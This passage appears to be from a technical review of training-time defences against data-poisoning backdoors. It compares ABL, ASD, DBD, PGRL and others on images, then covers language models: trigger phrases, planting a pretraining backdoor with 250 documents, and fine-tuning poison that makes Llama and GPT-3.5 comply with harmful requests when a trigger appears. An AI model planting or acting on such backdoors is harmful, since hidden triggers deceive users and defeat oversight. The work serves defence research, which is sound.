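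ABL can also reduce clean accuracy. When Zhao and Wressnegger ran it against the label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 94.25% to 79.39%, the largest drop of their six attacks on that network. The isolated images may be part of the reason. Unlearning a patched airplane discourages a correct answer, unlike unlearning a patched frog labelled "airplane". A network that rarely predicts "airplane" has a low attack success rate even if it still responds to the patch. But misclassifying every airplane would lower accuracy by at most ten points, so something else must have contributed to the drop.

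The attack can also fail when no defence is used. Gao and colleagues found that it succeeded 99.9% of the time with ResNet-18 and VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, but only 7.2% of the time with MobileNet and 2.3% with DenseNet-121. CutMix, a form of data augmentation that pastes a piece of one training image into another and mixes their labels, reduced the attack's success rate with ResNet-18 to 1.1% and kept clean accuracy at 96.1%. Because ordinary augmentation can stop this attack, it is a weak test of a defence. The other five attacks all still succeeded more than 99% of the time with CutMix.

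ASD also did well against the label-consistent attack. With 0.6% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, or 300 images, the attack succeeded 3.1% of the time, and 2.0% when Gao and colleagues doubled the limit on the pixel changes. With one trusted seed image per class instead of ten, it still succeeded only 3.6% of the time, while Blend and WaNet succeeded more than 99% of the time. ASD has to enlarge its clean pool slowly. When it added images faster during the first stage, many poisoned ones got in, especially under the label-consistent attack and WaNet.

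### Do correct labels or low rates do the damage?

Guo and colleagues allow a better comparison because they tested a dirty-label and a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 at the same poisoning rates. Their clean-label attack, "Freq", adds a high-frequency pattern to images of the target class. At a 5% rate, the attack altered half of that class and succeeded 99% of the time without a defence. At 0.3%, it altered 150 images and succeeded 70% of the time.

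| Defence | Poisoned flagged, 5% rate | Clean flagged, 5% rate | Poisoned flagged, 0.3% rate | Clean flagged, 0.3% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | 93% | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| PIPD | 91% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| ASD | 91% | 49% | 62% | 49% |
| VaB | 100% | 41% | 100% | 48% |
| DBD | 30% | 51% | 64% | 49% |
| D-ST | 30% | 18% | 91% | 80% |
| Confusion training | 100% | 56% | 73% | 67% |

The poisoning rate affects ABL far more than the labels do. ABL flagged 93% of the clean-label Freq samples at the higher rate and 1% at the lower, compared with 95% and 2% for the dirty-label patch attack. PIPD's detection rate drops in the same way. At the lower rate, ASD flagged only 12% of the dirty-label poison but a larger share of the clean-label poison.

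The labels matter more for DBD. It flagged at least 99% of the poisoned samples in the patch attack at both poisoning rates, but only 30% of the Freq samples at the 5% rate. It also flagged 51% of the clean images, so it was more likely to flag a clean image than a poisoned one. This can happen when the features learned without labels also encode the trigger. The classifier can then use both the airplane and the trigger to predict the label "airplane", which makes the loss on a triggered airplane even lower.

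DBD seems to have made Freq stronger at the lower rate. The attack succeeded 70% of the time on an undefended network but more than 89% after DBD. However, Freq comes from research on attacking self-supervised learning, which DBD uses to train its features, so Freq's success doesn't mean every clean-label attack will get past DBD.

### Conflicting results for DBD

The label-consistent attack should be easier for DBD than Freq, because the attacker makes its images hard to recognise. If DBD's features for the altered airplanes resemble those of another class, the label "airplane" should have a high loss. When Gao and colleagues poisoned a quarter of the target class, DBD cut the attack's success rate to 0.1% on CIFAR-10 and to at most 0.3% on three other datasets.

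Zhao and Wressnegger found the opposite on CIFAR-10, where the attack succeeded every time against DBD. DBD flagged 50.46% of the poisoned images, about what it would have caught by picking half the dataset at random. On GTSRB, with the same type of network, it flagged all the poisoned images and the attack never succeeded.

Several differences may explain the conflict on CIFAR-10. Zhao and Wressnegger poisoned half of the target class instead of a quarter, so a poor split would leave more poison behind. They also used airplanes as the target, while Gao and colleagues used cats, which are often harder for networks to recognise. The pixel changes are meant to mislead an ordinary classifier, and features learned without labels may respond to them differently. DBD's features for an altered airplane would then still resemble those of other airplanes.

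The published split for CIFAR-10 is also hard to reconcile with the stated set-up, in which half of the target class is poisoned. The split's precision and true positive rate imply about 5,000 poisoned images, which is the whole class. The split figures are identical for two different types of network. The attack's 100% success rate is less doubtful, but the split figures are weak evidence for why DBD failed.

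### Removing a correct label removes little

DBD, ASD and VaB all keep training on suspected images without their labels, which helps when the labels are false. But if an image shows an airplane with a trigger, and "airplane" is also the label the attacker wants, the network will probably guess "airplane". Training on that guess can restore the link between the trigger and the label that the defence was designed to remove.

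This may be why VaB failed against Freq at both rates even though it flagged every poisoned image. Guo and colleagues attribute the failure partly to semi-supervised learning, which earlier researchers had found vulnerable to clean-label attacks. ASD also trains on its suspects without labels, yet it held Freq below 10% at the 5% rate. Still, discarding suspected images seems safer when the attack may be clean-label, as long as the defence doesn't flag half of the dataset.

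HARVEY discards the training samples it flags as poisoned. Zhao and Wressnegger report that, against the label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10, it flagged 99.92% of the poisoned images with an isolation precision of 60.72%.

### Cover samples

An attacker can also slow the fitting by adding cover samples, such as patched frogs correctly labelled "frog", which work against the poisoned samples.

The toy model makes the conflict explicit. Take the dirty-label version, in which the attacker poisons a fraction *r* of the set, and add a fraction *c* of cover samples from class −1. After the first step,

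trigger weight = (*η*/2) · (*r* − *c*)*a*

poisoned margin = (*η*/2) · [(*r* − *c*)*a*² − (1 − 2*r*)*m*²]

When poisoned and cover samples make up equal shares of the data, the trigger weight stays at zero however large the trigger is. The poisoned margin is then negative, so the loss on poisoned samples rises while the loss on clean samples falls, as happens with ordinary mislabelled data. Cover samples from the target class would not have this effect, because their correct label is the one the attacker wants.

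In a linear model, this cancellation would also prevent the backdoor. A deep network can learn to distinguish poisoned from cover samples by combining the trigger with other features, which two separate weights can't do. Guo and colleagues tested AdapBlend, a dirty-label attack that uses cover samples and a different trigger at test time than in training. Without a defence, it succeeded 82% of the time at a 5% poisoning rate and 51% at 0.3%. Their patch attack, which is less stealthy, succeeded at least 99% of the time at both rates.

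| Defence | Poisoned flagged, 5% rate | Clean flagged, 5% rate | Poisoned flagged, 0.3% rate | Clean flagged, 0.3% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | 0% | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| PIPD | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ASD | 39% | 51% | 33% | 50% |
| VaB | 5% | 25% | 8% | 45% |
| DBD | 97% | 47% | 100% | 50% |
| D-ST | 29% | 27% | 21% | 19% |
| Confusion training | 91% | 62% | 64% | 69% |

Unlike Freq, AdapBlend defeats ABL at the higher poisoning rate too. Picking 5% of the images at random would have caught about 125 of the 2,500 poisoned ones, while ABL's figure rounds to zero. ABL selects the images with the lowest losses, but after ten epochs the poisoned images tended to have higher losses than the clean ones at both rates. DBD selects high-loss images and flagged nearly all of the poisoned ones.

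PIPD's designers had reported that it stopped AdapBlend, but Guo and colleagues found that it does so only when the poisoned dataset contains no cover samples.

ASD's meta-split also depends on fast fitting, and ASD flagged a smaller share of the poisoned images than of the clean ones at both rates.

Some cover samples hide the poison less well. WaNet also uses them, but HARVEY still flagged nearly all of WaNet's poisoned images in tests by Zhao and Wressnegger. WaNet adds a random disturbance to the warp in its cover samples, so they don't contradict exactly the same trigger. ABL's results on WaNet depended heavily on the network, with success rates of 4.14% for the small WideResNet and 55.81% for ResNet-18.

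Combining cover samples with correctly labelled poisoned samples can make the attack fail. When Guo and colleagues added cover samples to Freq, its success rate on an undefended network fell to 2% at both poisoning rates. The network can already classify the poisoned airplanes without the trigger, and the cover samples penalise it for using the trigger on anything else, so training does little to reinforce the backdoor.

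### Attacks designed around one defence

A defence may stop standard attacks and still fail against an attacker who knows how it works. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could try to keep the loss on poisoned samples above ABL's threshold. In 2021, they thought it was unclear how anyone could do this without controlling the training, but AdapBlend does it through the data alone.

Gao and colleagues tested an adaptive attack on ASD's last stage, which treats a large drop in loss as a sign of poison. Their attacker knows the dataset and the type of network, trains a clean network as a surrogate for the defender's, and optimises a trigger so that poisoned samples produce small gradients on the surrogate. The loss on these samples should then drop little when ASD trains a copy of the network. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time without a defence and 1.4% of the time against ASD.

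This result is weaker evidence for ASD than it appears. A sample's gradient is small when the network already gives its label a high probability, so the attacker is in effect looking for a pattern that makes a clean network predict "airplane". If the pattern also worked on the defender's network, poisoned samples would have a low loss from the start and could enter the clean pool before the meta-split. Gao and colleagues suspect that the pattern transferred poorly from the surrogate to the defender's network. If so, the test measured the quality of the surrogate as well as the strength of the defence.

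The DBD paper gives a similar explanation for the failure of its own optimised trigger. An attacker with a better surrogate, such as one trained with the defence in place, might succeed where these attacks failed. AdapBlend's cover samples already weaken ASD more than the trigger built to defeat it does. HARVEY's adaptive test doesn't settle the question either, because it left the trigger as easy to learn as before.

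Guo and colleagues tested their defence, PGRL, against an attacker with a much better surrogate. This attacker knows the details of PGRL and includes it when optimising the trigger. The poisoned samples keep their correct labels, and the trigger is designed to make their features resemble those of ordinary images in the target class. The table shows how often the resulting trigger succeeded.

| Training method | No poison in the training set | 5% poisoned |
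|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63% | 71% |
| PGRL | 64% | 66% |

The attack gets past PGRL, but its trigger works almost as well on a network trained only on clean data. Poisoning raises the success rate by eight percentage points without a defence and by only two with PGRL. The trigger is mostly an adversarial example, a pattern that exploits what any network learns from clean data, so filtering the training set cannot remove that part of its effect. An adaptive test therefore needs the success rate on a cleanly trained network as a baseline.

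The same distinction matters for Narcissus, the clean-label attack with an optimised trigger. Guo and colleagues did not test it because it also relies on a trigger that transfers between networks.

### Using trusted images as reference points

Prototype-Guided Robust Learning (PGRL) first trains the network on its 100 trusted images for five epochs. It then averages the features of each class's trusted images into a "prototype" and gives every training image a provisional label by comparing it with all ten prototypes. If the provisional label differs from the one in the dataset, PGRL doesn't train on the image in that step.

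Simply choosing the nearest prototype can fail badly early in training, when almost every image may be closest to the same one. PGRL therefore assigns the provisional labels for a whole batch together. It chooses probabilities *Q*ᵢⱼ, for image *i* and class *j*, that maximise

Σ *Q*ᵢⱼ · similarity(*i*, *j*) + *ε* · entropy(*Q*)

while each class receives roughly the same total. Without this balancing step, clean accuracy was 16% and the patch attack succeeded 99% of the time. With it, accuracy was 92% and the success rate 1%.

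The second part of PGRL gives each image a weight. If *q* measures how close the image's features are to those of trusted images with the same label, the weight is 1 when *q* is above a threshold *τ*, and otherwise

weight = 2 · (*q* − *q*ₘᵢₙ) / (*τ* − *q*ₘᵢₙ) − 1

The furthest image gets a weight of −1, which makes the network unlearn it. Guo and colleagues set *τ* so that 90% of the images have a weight of 1. At most 10% of the images can then have a negative weight, which suits their poisoning rates but could be too few for a heavily poisoned dataset.

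The two parts catch different attacks. The table shows the share of poisoned images that each flagged, at poisoning rates of 5% and 0.3%.

| Method | Patch, 5% | Patch, 0.3% | AdapBlend, 5% | AdapBlend, 0.3% | Freq, 5% | Freq, 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional labels only | 1% | 5% | 98% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Weights only | 98% | 99% | 99% | 7% | 91% | 97% |
| Both | 99% | 100% | 96% | 86% | 93% | 93% |

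Comparing labels finds none of the Freq samples, since an airplane labelled "airplane" matches its prototype. It also fails against the patch, which the network learns so early that patched frogs soon get the provisional label "airplane". It works against AdapBlend, whose cover samples delay the learning of the trigger. This delay defeats ABL, but it also means that the network still recognises the object in a poisoned image, so the comparison exposes the false label.

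The weights depend on poisoned images having unusual features. AdapBlend's cover samples reduce that difference, and with only 150 poisoned images, the weights alone missed 93% of them. Both parts together missed 14%, or about 21 images. Even so, no attack in these tests succeeded more than 2% of the time against the finished network. PGRL flagged at most 3% of clean images and took 4.4 hours, compared with 3.8 for ordinary training.

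PGRL also cut the success rate of Combat, another clean-label attack, from 92% to below 0.5%. Combat uses a second network to generate a different trigger for each image. But Guo and colleagues had to make the trigger more than ten times stronger than in the original work, because at the original strength the attack succeeded less than 32% of the time in their set-up. A stronger trigger probably also moves the poisoned images further from the trusted ones, which makes them easier to find.

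Confusion training, an older method, can give similar protection with more trusted data. With 2,000 trusted images, it worked against AdapBlend, Freq and the patch attack, and the finished networks kept more than 91% accuracy with attack success rates below 9%. With 100 images, accuracy fell below 88% in every case. PGRL needs fewer trusted images, and Guo and colleagues tried it with as few as one per class. It still flagged 99% of the poisoned images in the patch attack at a 5% poisoning rate, but clean accuracy fell to 87%.

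## Does fast fitting reveal poisoned data in language models?

In most of the image experiments, a network starts from random weights, trains on the same data dozens of times and makes one prediction per sample. Language models usually differ in all three ways. They are first pretrained on a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), then fine-tuned for a task. Fine-tuning lasts a few epochs, sometimes only one. A model that generates text predicts every token of its answer, so one training sample can have hundreds of losses.

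When a model trains for only one epoch, it computes the loss on each sample once, before training on it, so the sample has no loss curve. A defender can save checkpoints and compute the losses again, but each checkpoint requires another pass over the data. TellTale, which Gao, Peng and colleagues report also works on audio and text, needs losses from many epochs.

### A fast drop on four tokens

Suppose an attacker poisons a set of questions and answers so that a trigger phrase in the question makes the model add a certain web link to its answer. One poisoned answer is 200 tokens long, and the link takes up four of them.

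| | Loss on each of the 196 ordinary tokens | Loss on each of the 4 link tokens | Average over the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model learns the trigger | 1.0 | 8.0 | 1.14 |
| After it learns the trigger | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.98 |

The loss on the link falls by more than 99%, but the answer's average loss falls by only 0.16. If the average loss of clean answers ranges from 0.5 for a standard recipe to 1.5 for a poem, ranking answers by average loss won't pick out the poisoned one.

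Ranking single tokens avoids the averaging, but many ordinary tokens also have a loss near zero, such as the second half of a common word. How much the loss drops, which ASD's meta-split uses, might be a better sign, though stock phrases that recur in the clean answers would also show large drops.

Text classifiers don't have this problem because they give one label to a whole text. The main experiments on fast fitting in these classifiers date from 2022 and 2023 and mostly use models that are small by current standards.

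### The task before the trigger

Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to classify film reviews from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. The attacker had inserted meaningless words such as "cf" into some of the reviews and changed their labels. Accuracy on ordinary reviews rose before the attack success rate did, the opposite of the order Li and colleagues had seen in images.

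Their defence keeps the model in the early period, which they call moderate fitting, by using fewer epochs, a lower learning rate, or a bottleneck that restricts how freely the weights can change. In one test, narrowing the bottleneck from 32 dimensions to 4 cut the attack success rate from 97.15% to 8.11%, while accuracy fell from 94.51% to 93.68%.

Pretraining is a likely reason for the reversed order. Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained image network on poisoned CIFAR-10 at a low learning rate. It learned the ordinary task before a patch trigger, which fits the earlier finding that a pretrained encoder no longer learns BadNets samples faster than clean ones. But fewer epochs and a lower learning rate did not protect against a blended trigger.

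The defence also works better when the trigger is rare. When Zhu and colleagues mixed 6,920 film reviews with 464 news articles, none of them poisoned, the model with the narrowest bottleneck reached 92.20% accuracy on the reviews but only 71.21% on the news. With 32 dimensions, both figures were above 94%. The restricted model learns rare patterns less well, so an attacker can weaken the defence by adding more poisoned samples. The success rate of an attack that rephrases reviews into a fixed sentence structure rose from 42.11% at a 10% poisoning rate to 65.90% at 20%.

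Zhu and colleagues tracked accuracy and attack success, but not the loss on each sample. If the losses follow the same order, poisoned reviews would have a high loss early in fine-tuning, and ABL would isolate easy clean reviews instead of poisoned ones.

### The trigger first, in the lower layers

In *Setting the Trap*, Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) found fast fitting in the same model and dataset by training a small classifier on the output of one layer at a time. They froze RoBERTa and poisoned 5% of the reviews. On the lower layers, the classifier had closely fitted the poisoned samples after 300 steps, or about 1.4 epochs, while its loss on clean samples was still much higher.

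The lower layers mostly represent words and phrases, which is enough to recognise a trigger. Judging a review depends on its meaning, which the higher layers represent. This is compatible with the result for moderate fitting, because the complete model already has useful features for the task and a classifier on the first few layers doesn't.

Tang and colleagues use the difference to build a "honeypot", a small classifier on the first layer that is supposed to absorb the backdoor. If *p* is the probability it gives a sample's label, its loss is

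(1 − *p*^*q*) / *q*, with *q* = 0.5

The gradient of this loss is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by √*p*. A sample at *p* = 0.9 keeps 95% of its push and a sample at *p* = 0.1 keeps 32%, so the honeypot concentrates on what it already finds easy, which is mostly poison. A second classifier on the full model learns the real task. For each sample, the defence computes

*W* = honeypot's loss / task classifier's recent average loss

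and the task classifier ignores samples with *W* below 0.1. If the recent average is 0.5, a triggered review with a honeypot loss of 0.02 gets a *W* of 0.04 and has no influence. A clean review with a honeypot loss of 0.6 gets 1.2 and counts as usual.

Without a defence, all four attacks on SST-2 always succeeded. With the honeypot, the success rate was 6.56% for an inserted word, 7.71% for an inserted sentence, 20.87% for text rewritten in a biblical style and 22.90% for a fixed sentence structure. With moderate fitting, the rates in the same tests were much higher, at 16.35% for the inserted word and 52% to 61% for the others. Zhu and colleagues had reported rates of 7.89% and about 42% for moderate fitting, using different settings for different attacks.

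The threshold of 0.1 matters a great deal. At 0.05, the attack using the inserted word succeeded 34.57% of the time, but clean accuracy was 93.57%, almost the same as at 0.1, so a defender who didn't know the trigger would see nothing wrong. A threshold that is too high is easier to notice, since 0.8 cut accuracy to 67.10%.

The honeypot also held up fairly well against attacks meant to slow the fitting. When Tang and colleagues used the fewest poisoned samples that still gave a success rate above 90%, the defence cut that rate to 7.56%. When they turned half of the triggered samples into cover samples, the attack succeeded 18.31% of the time after the defence. Combining both methods with incomplete triggers in the training data raised the rate to 24.90%. Cover samples had completely defeated ABL in the AdapBlend tests on images, though those tests used a different kind of trigger.

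### Leaving the shortcut to a weaker model

The denoised product of experts, from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *From Shortcuts to Triggers*, also uses a shallow part of the network to absorb the backdoor. Its designers didn't measure fitting speed. They took from earlier work that triggers are easier to learn than the task, and trained a "trigger-only" model, made of the first few layers, together with a full-sized main model. During training, the two make a joint prediction

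softmax(log *p* + *β* log *b*)

where *p* and *b* are the class probabilities from the main and trigger-only models and *β* sets the weight of the latter. After training, the defender uses the main model alone.

Suppose there are two classes, *β* = 1, and the main model still gives each class a probability of 0.5. If the trigger-only model gives the label of a triggered review a probability of 0.99, the joint prediction is also 0.99, and the loss gradient at the main model's output has a magnitude of only 0.01. On a clean review where both models are undecided, the magnitude is 0.5. The main model therefore learns mostly from samples whose labels the trigger-only model can't predict.

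False labels remain a problem, so Liu and colleagues added four alternative methods for training with noisy labels. Symmetric cross-entropy, which DBD uses, had the highest attack success rates of the four on SST-2. R-Drop, which penalises a model when its predictions change as parts of the network are randomly switched off, worked best overall.

| Attack on SST-2, BERT model | ASR undefended | ASR with R-Drop version | ASR of a model trained on clean data |
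|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 97.81% | 6.14% | 11.18% |
| Inserted sentence | 99.78% | 12.61% | 21.93% |
| Fixed sentence structure | 95.83% | 23.03% | 25.22% |

Even a model trained without poison assigns a quarter of the rephrased reviews to the target class, presumably because rephrasing blurs their meaning. With the honeypot, BERT assigns 29.00% of them to that class under this kind of attack, so little of the backdoor may remain.

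Liu and colleagues also offer a way to choose settings without trusted data or the trigger. They treat samples as probably poisoned if the trigger-only model gives their label a very high probability and the main model does not, then look for settings that give the main model low accuracy on those samples. The defence also worked on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, where it kept the success rate of every attack on SST-2 to 19.54% or less. But the tasks were still classification, and Liu and colleagues expect text generation to require substantial changes to the method.

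### Models that write text

*Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) proposes a filter for training samples. It avoids retraining, so it presumably doesn't depend on tracking how the loss falls during training.

Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, use fast learning to test a finished model instead of its training data. They observe that a model with a backdoor learns a second one more easily. The defender makes up a new trigger and response and computes the suspect model's loss on them before any further training. If that loss is below a clean model's by more than a set margin, the suspect model probably has a backdoor. The test requires a clean model and doesn't identify the poisoned samples.

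### 250 documents in pretraining

An attacker who publishes text on the web may be able to poison pretraining. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents and succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

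The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The last column below is an inference from these figures. It assumes a perfect ranking and a defender who isolates 1% of the data, as ABL does.

| Model | Training tokens | Poisoned share | Best possible precision at 1% isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 0.35% |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 0.016% |

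For the larger model, the isolated 1% would contain 2.6 billion tokens, of which at best one in about 6,200 would be poisoned. The rate needed to isolate exactly the poison is about 22 times lower for the larger model than for the smaller one, so no fixed rate suits both. Discarding 1% of the text might be acceptable if the ranking reliably placed the poison in that 1%, but unlearning that text would mean training the model to do badly on billions of tokens of ordinary text.

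A filter wouldn't have to find every poisoned document. Removing 150 of the 250 would leave 100, which weren't enough for the attack to work in these tests. However, the attacker could plant more.

The loss on poisoned documents depends on what the attacker makes the model write. The random tokens come from a vocabulary of about 200,000, and even a model that has learned the backdoor perfectly can't predict which one comes next. Its loss should therefore stay around ln 200,000 ≈ 12.2 per random token. A search for the lowest losses would miss these documents. Searching for unusually high losses might find them, along with other garbled text.

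Souly and colleagues also resumed training a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model to plant a backdoor that switches its output from English to German. Here too, the number of poisoned samples mattered much more than their share of the data. If a model has already learned some German, the switch itself is probably the part that is hard to predict. After that, the next words are about as predictable as in any German text, so most of the backdoor's effect on the loss would fall on the first few tokens.

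Timing is another obstacle. By the time ABL isolates suspected samples, an image network has seen every poisoned sample 20 times. A fifth of the way through pretraining, these language models had seen about 50 of the 250 poisoned documents. Models of different sizes acquired the backdoors after a similar number of poisoned documents and at a similar stage of training. They learned quickly in terms of examples seen, but the defender gets no early period in which the poison stands out.

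Continued training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant, so the figure of 250 applies only to planting a backdoor.

### Fine-tuning depends on the count too

Souly and colleagues also poisoned the fine-tuning data of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. The training data also included an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, each followed by a refusal. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples had little effect on how many poisoned samples the attack needed. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface.

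A fixed number of poisoned samples can therefore be a substantial share of a small fine-tuning set but a tiny share of a large one. The defender's job is still much easier than in pretraining, because computing the loss on 100,000 samples several times is feasible. However, the Llama model trained for only one epoch. A harmful answer may also differ most from a refusal in its opening words, and a pretrained model may predict the rest fairly well, so a defender would probably have to examine the first few tokens separately.
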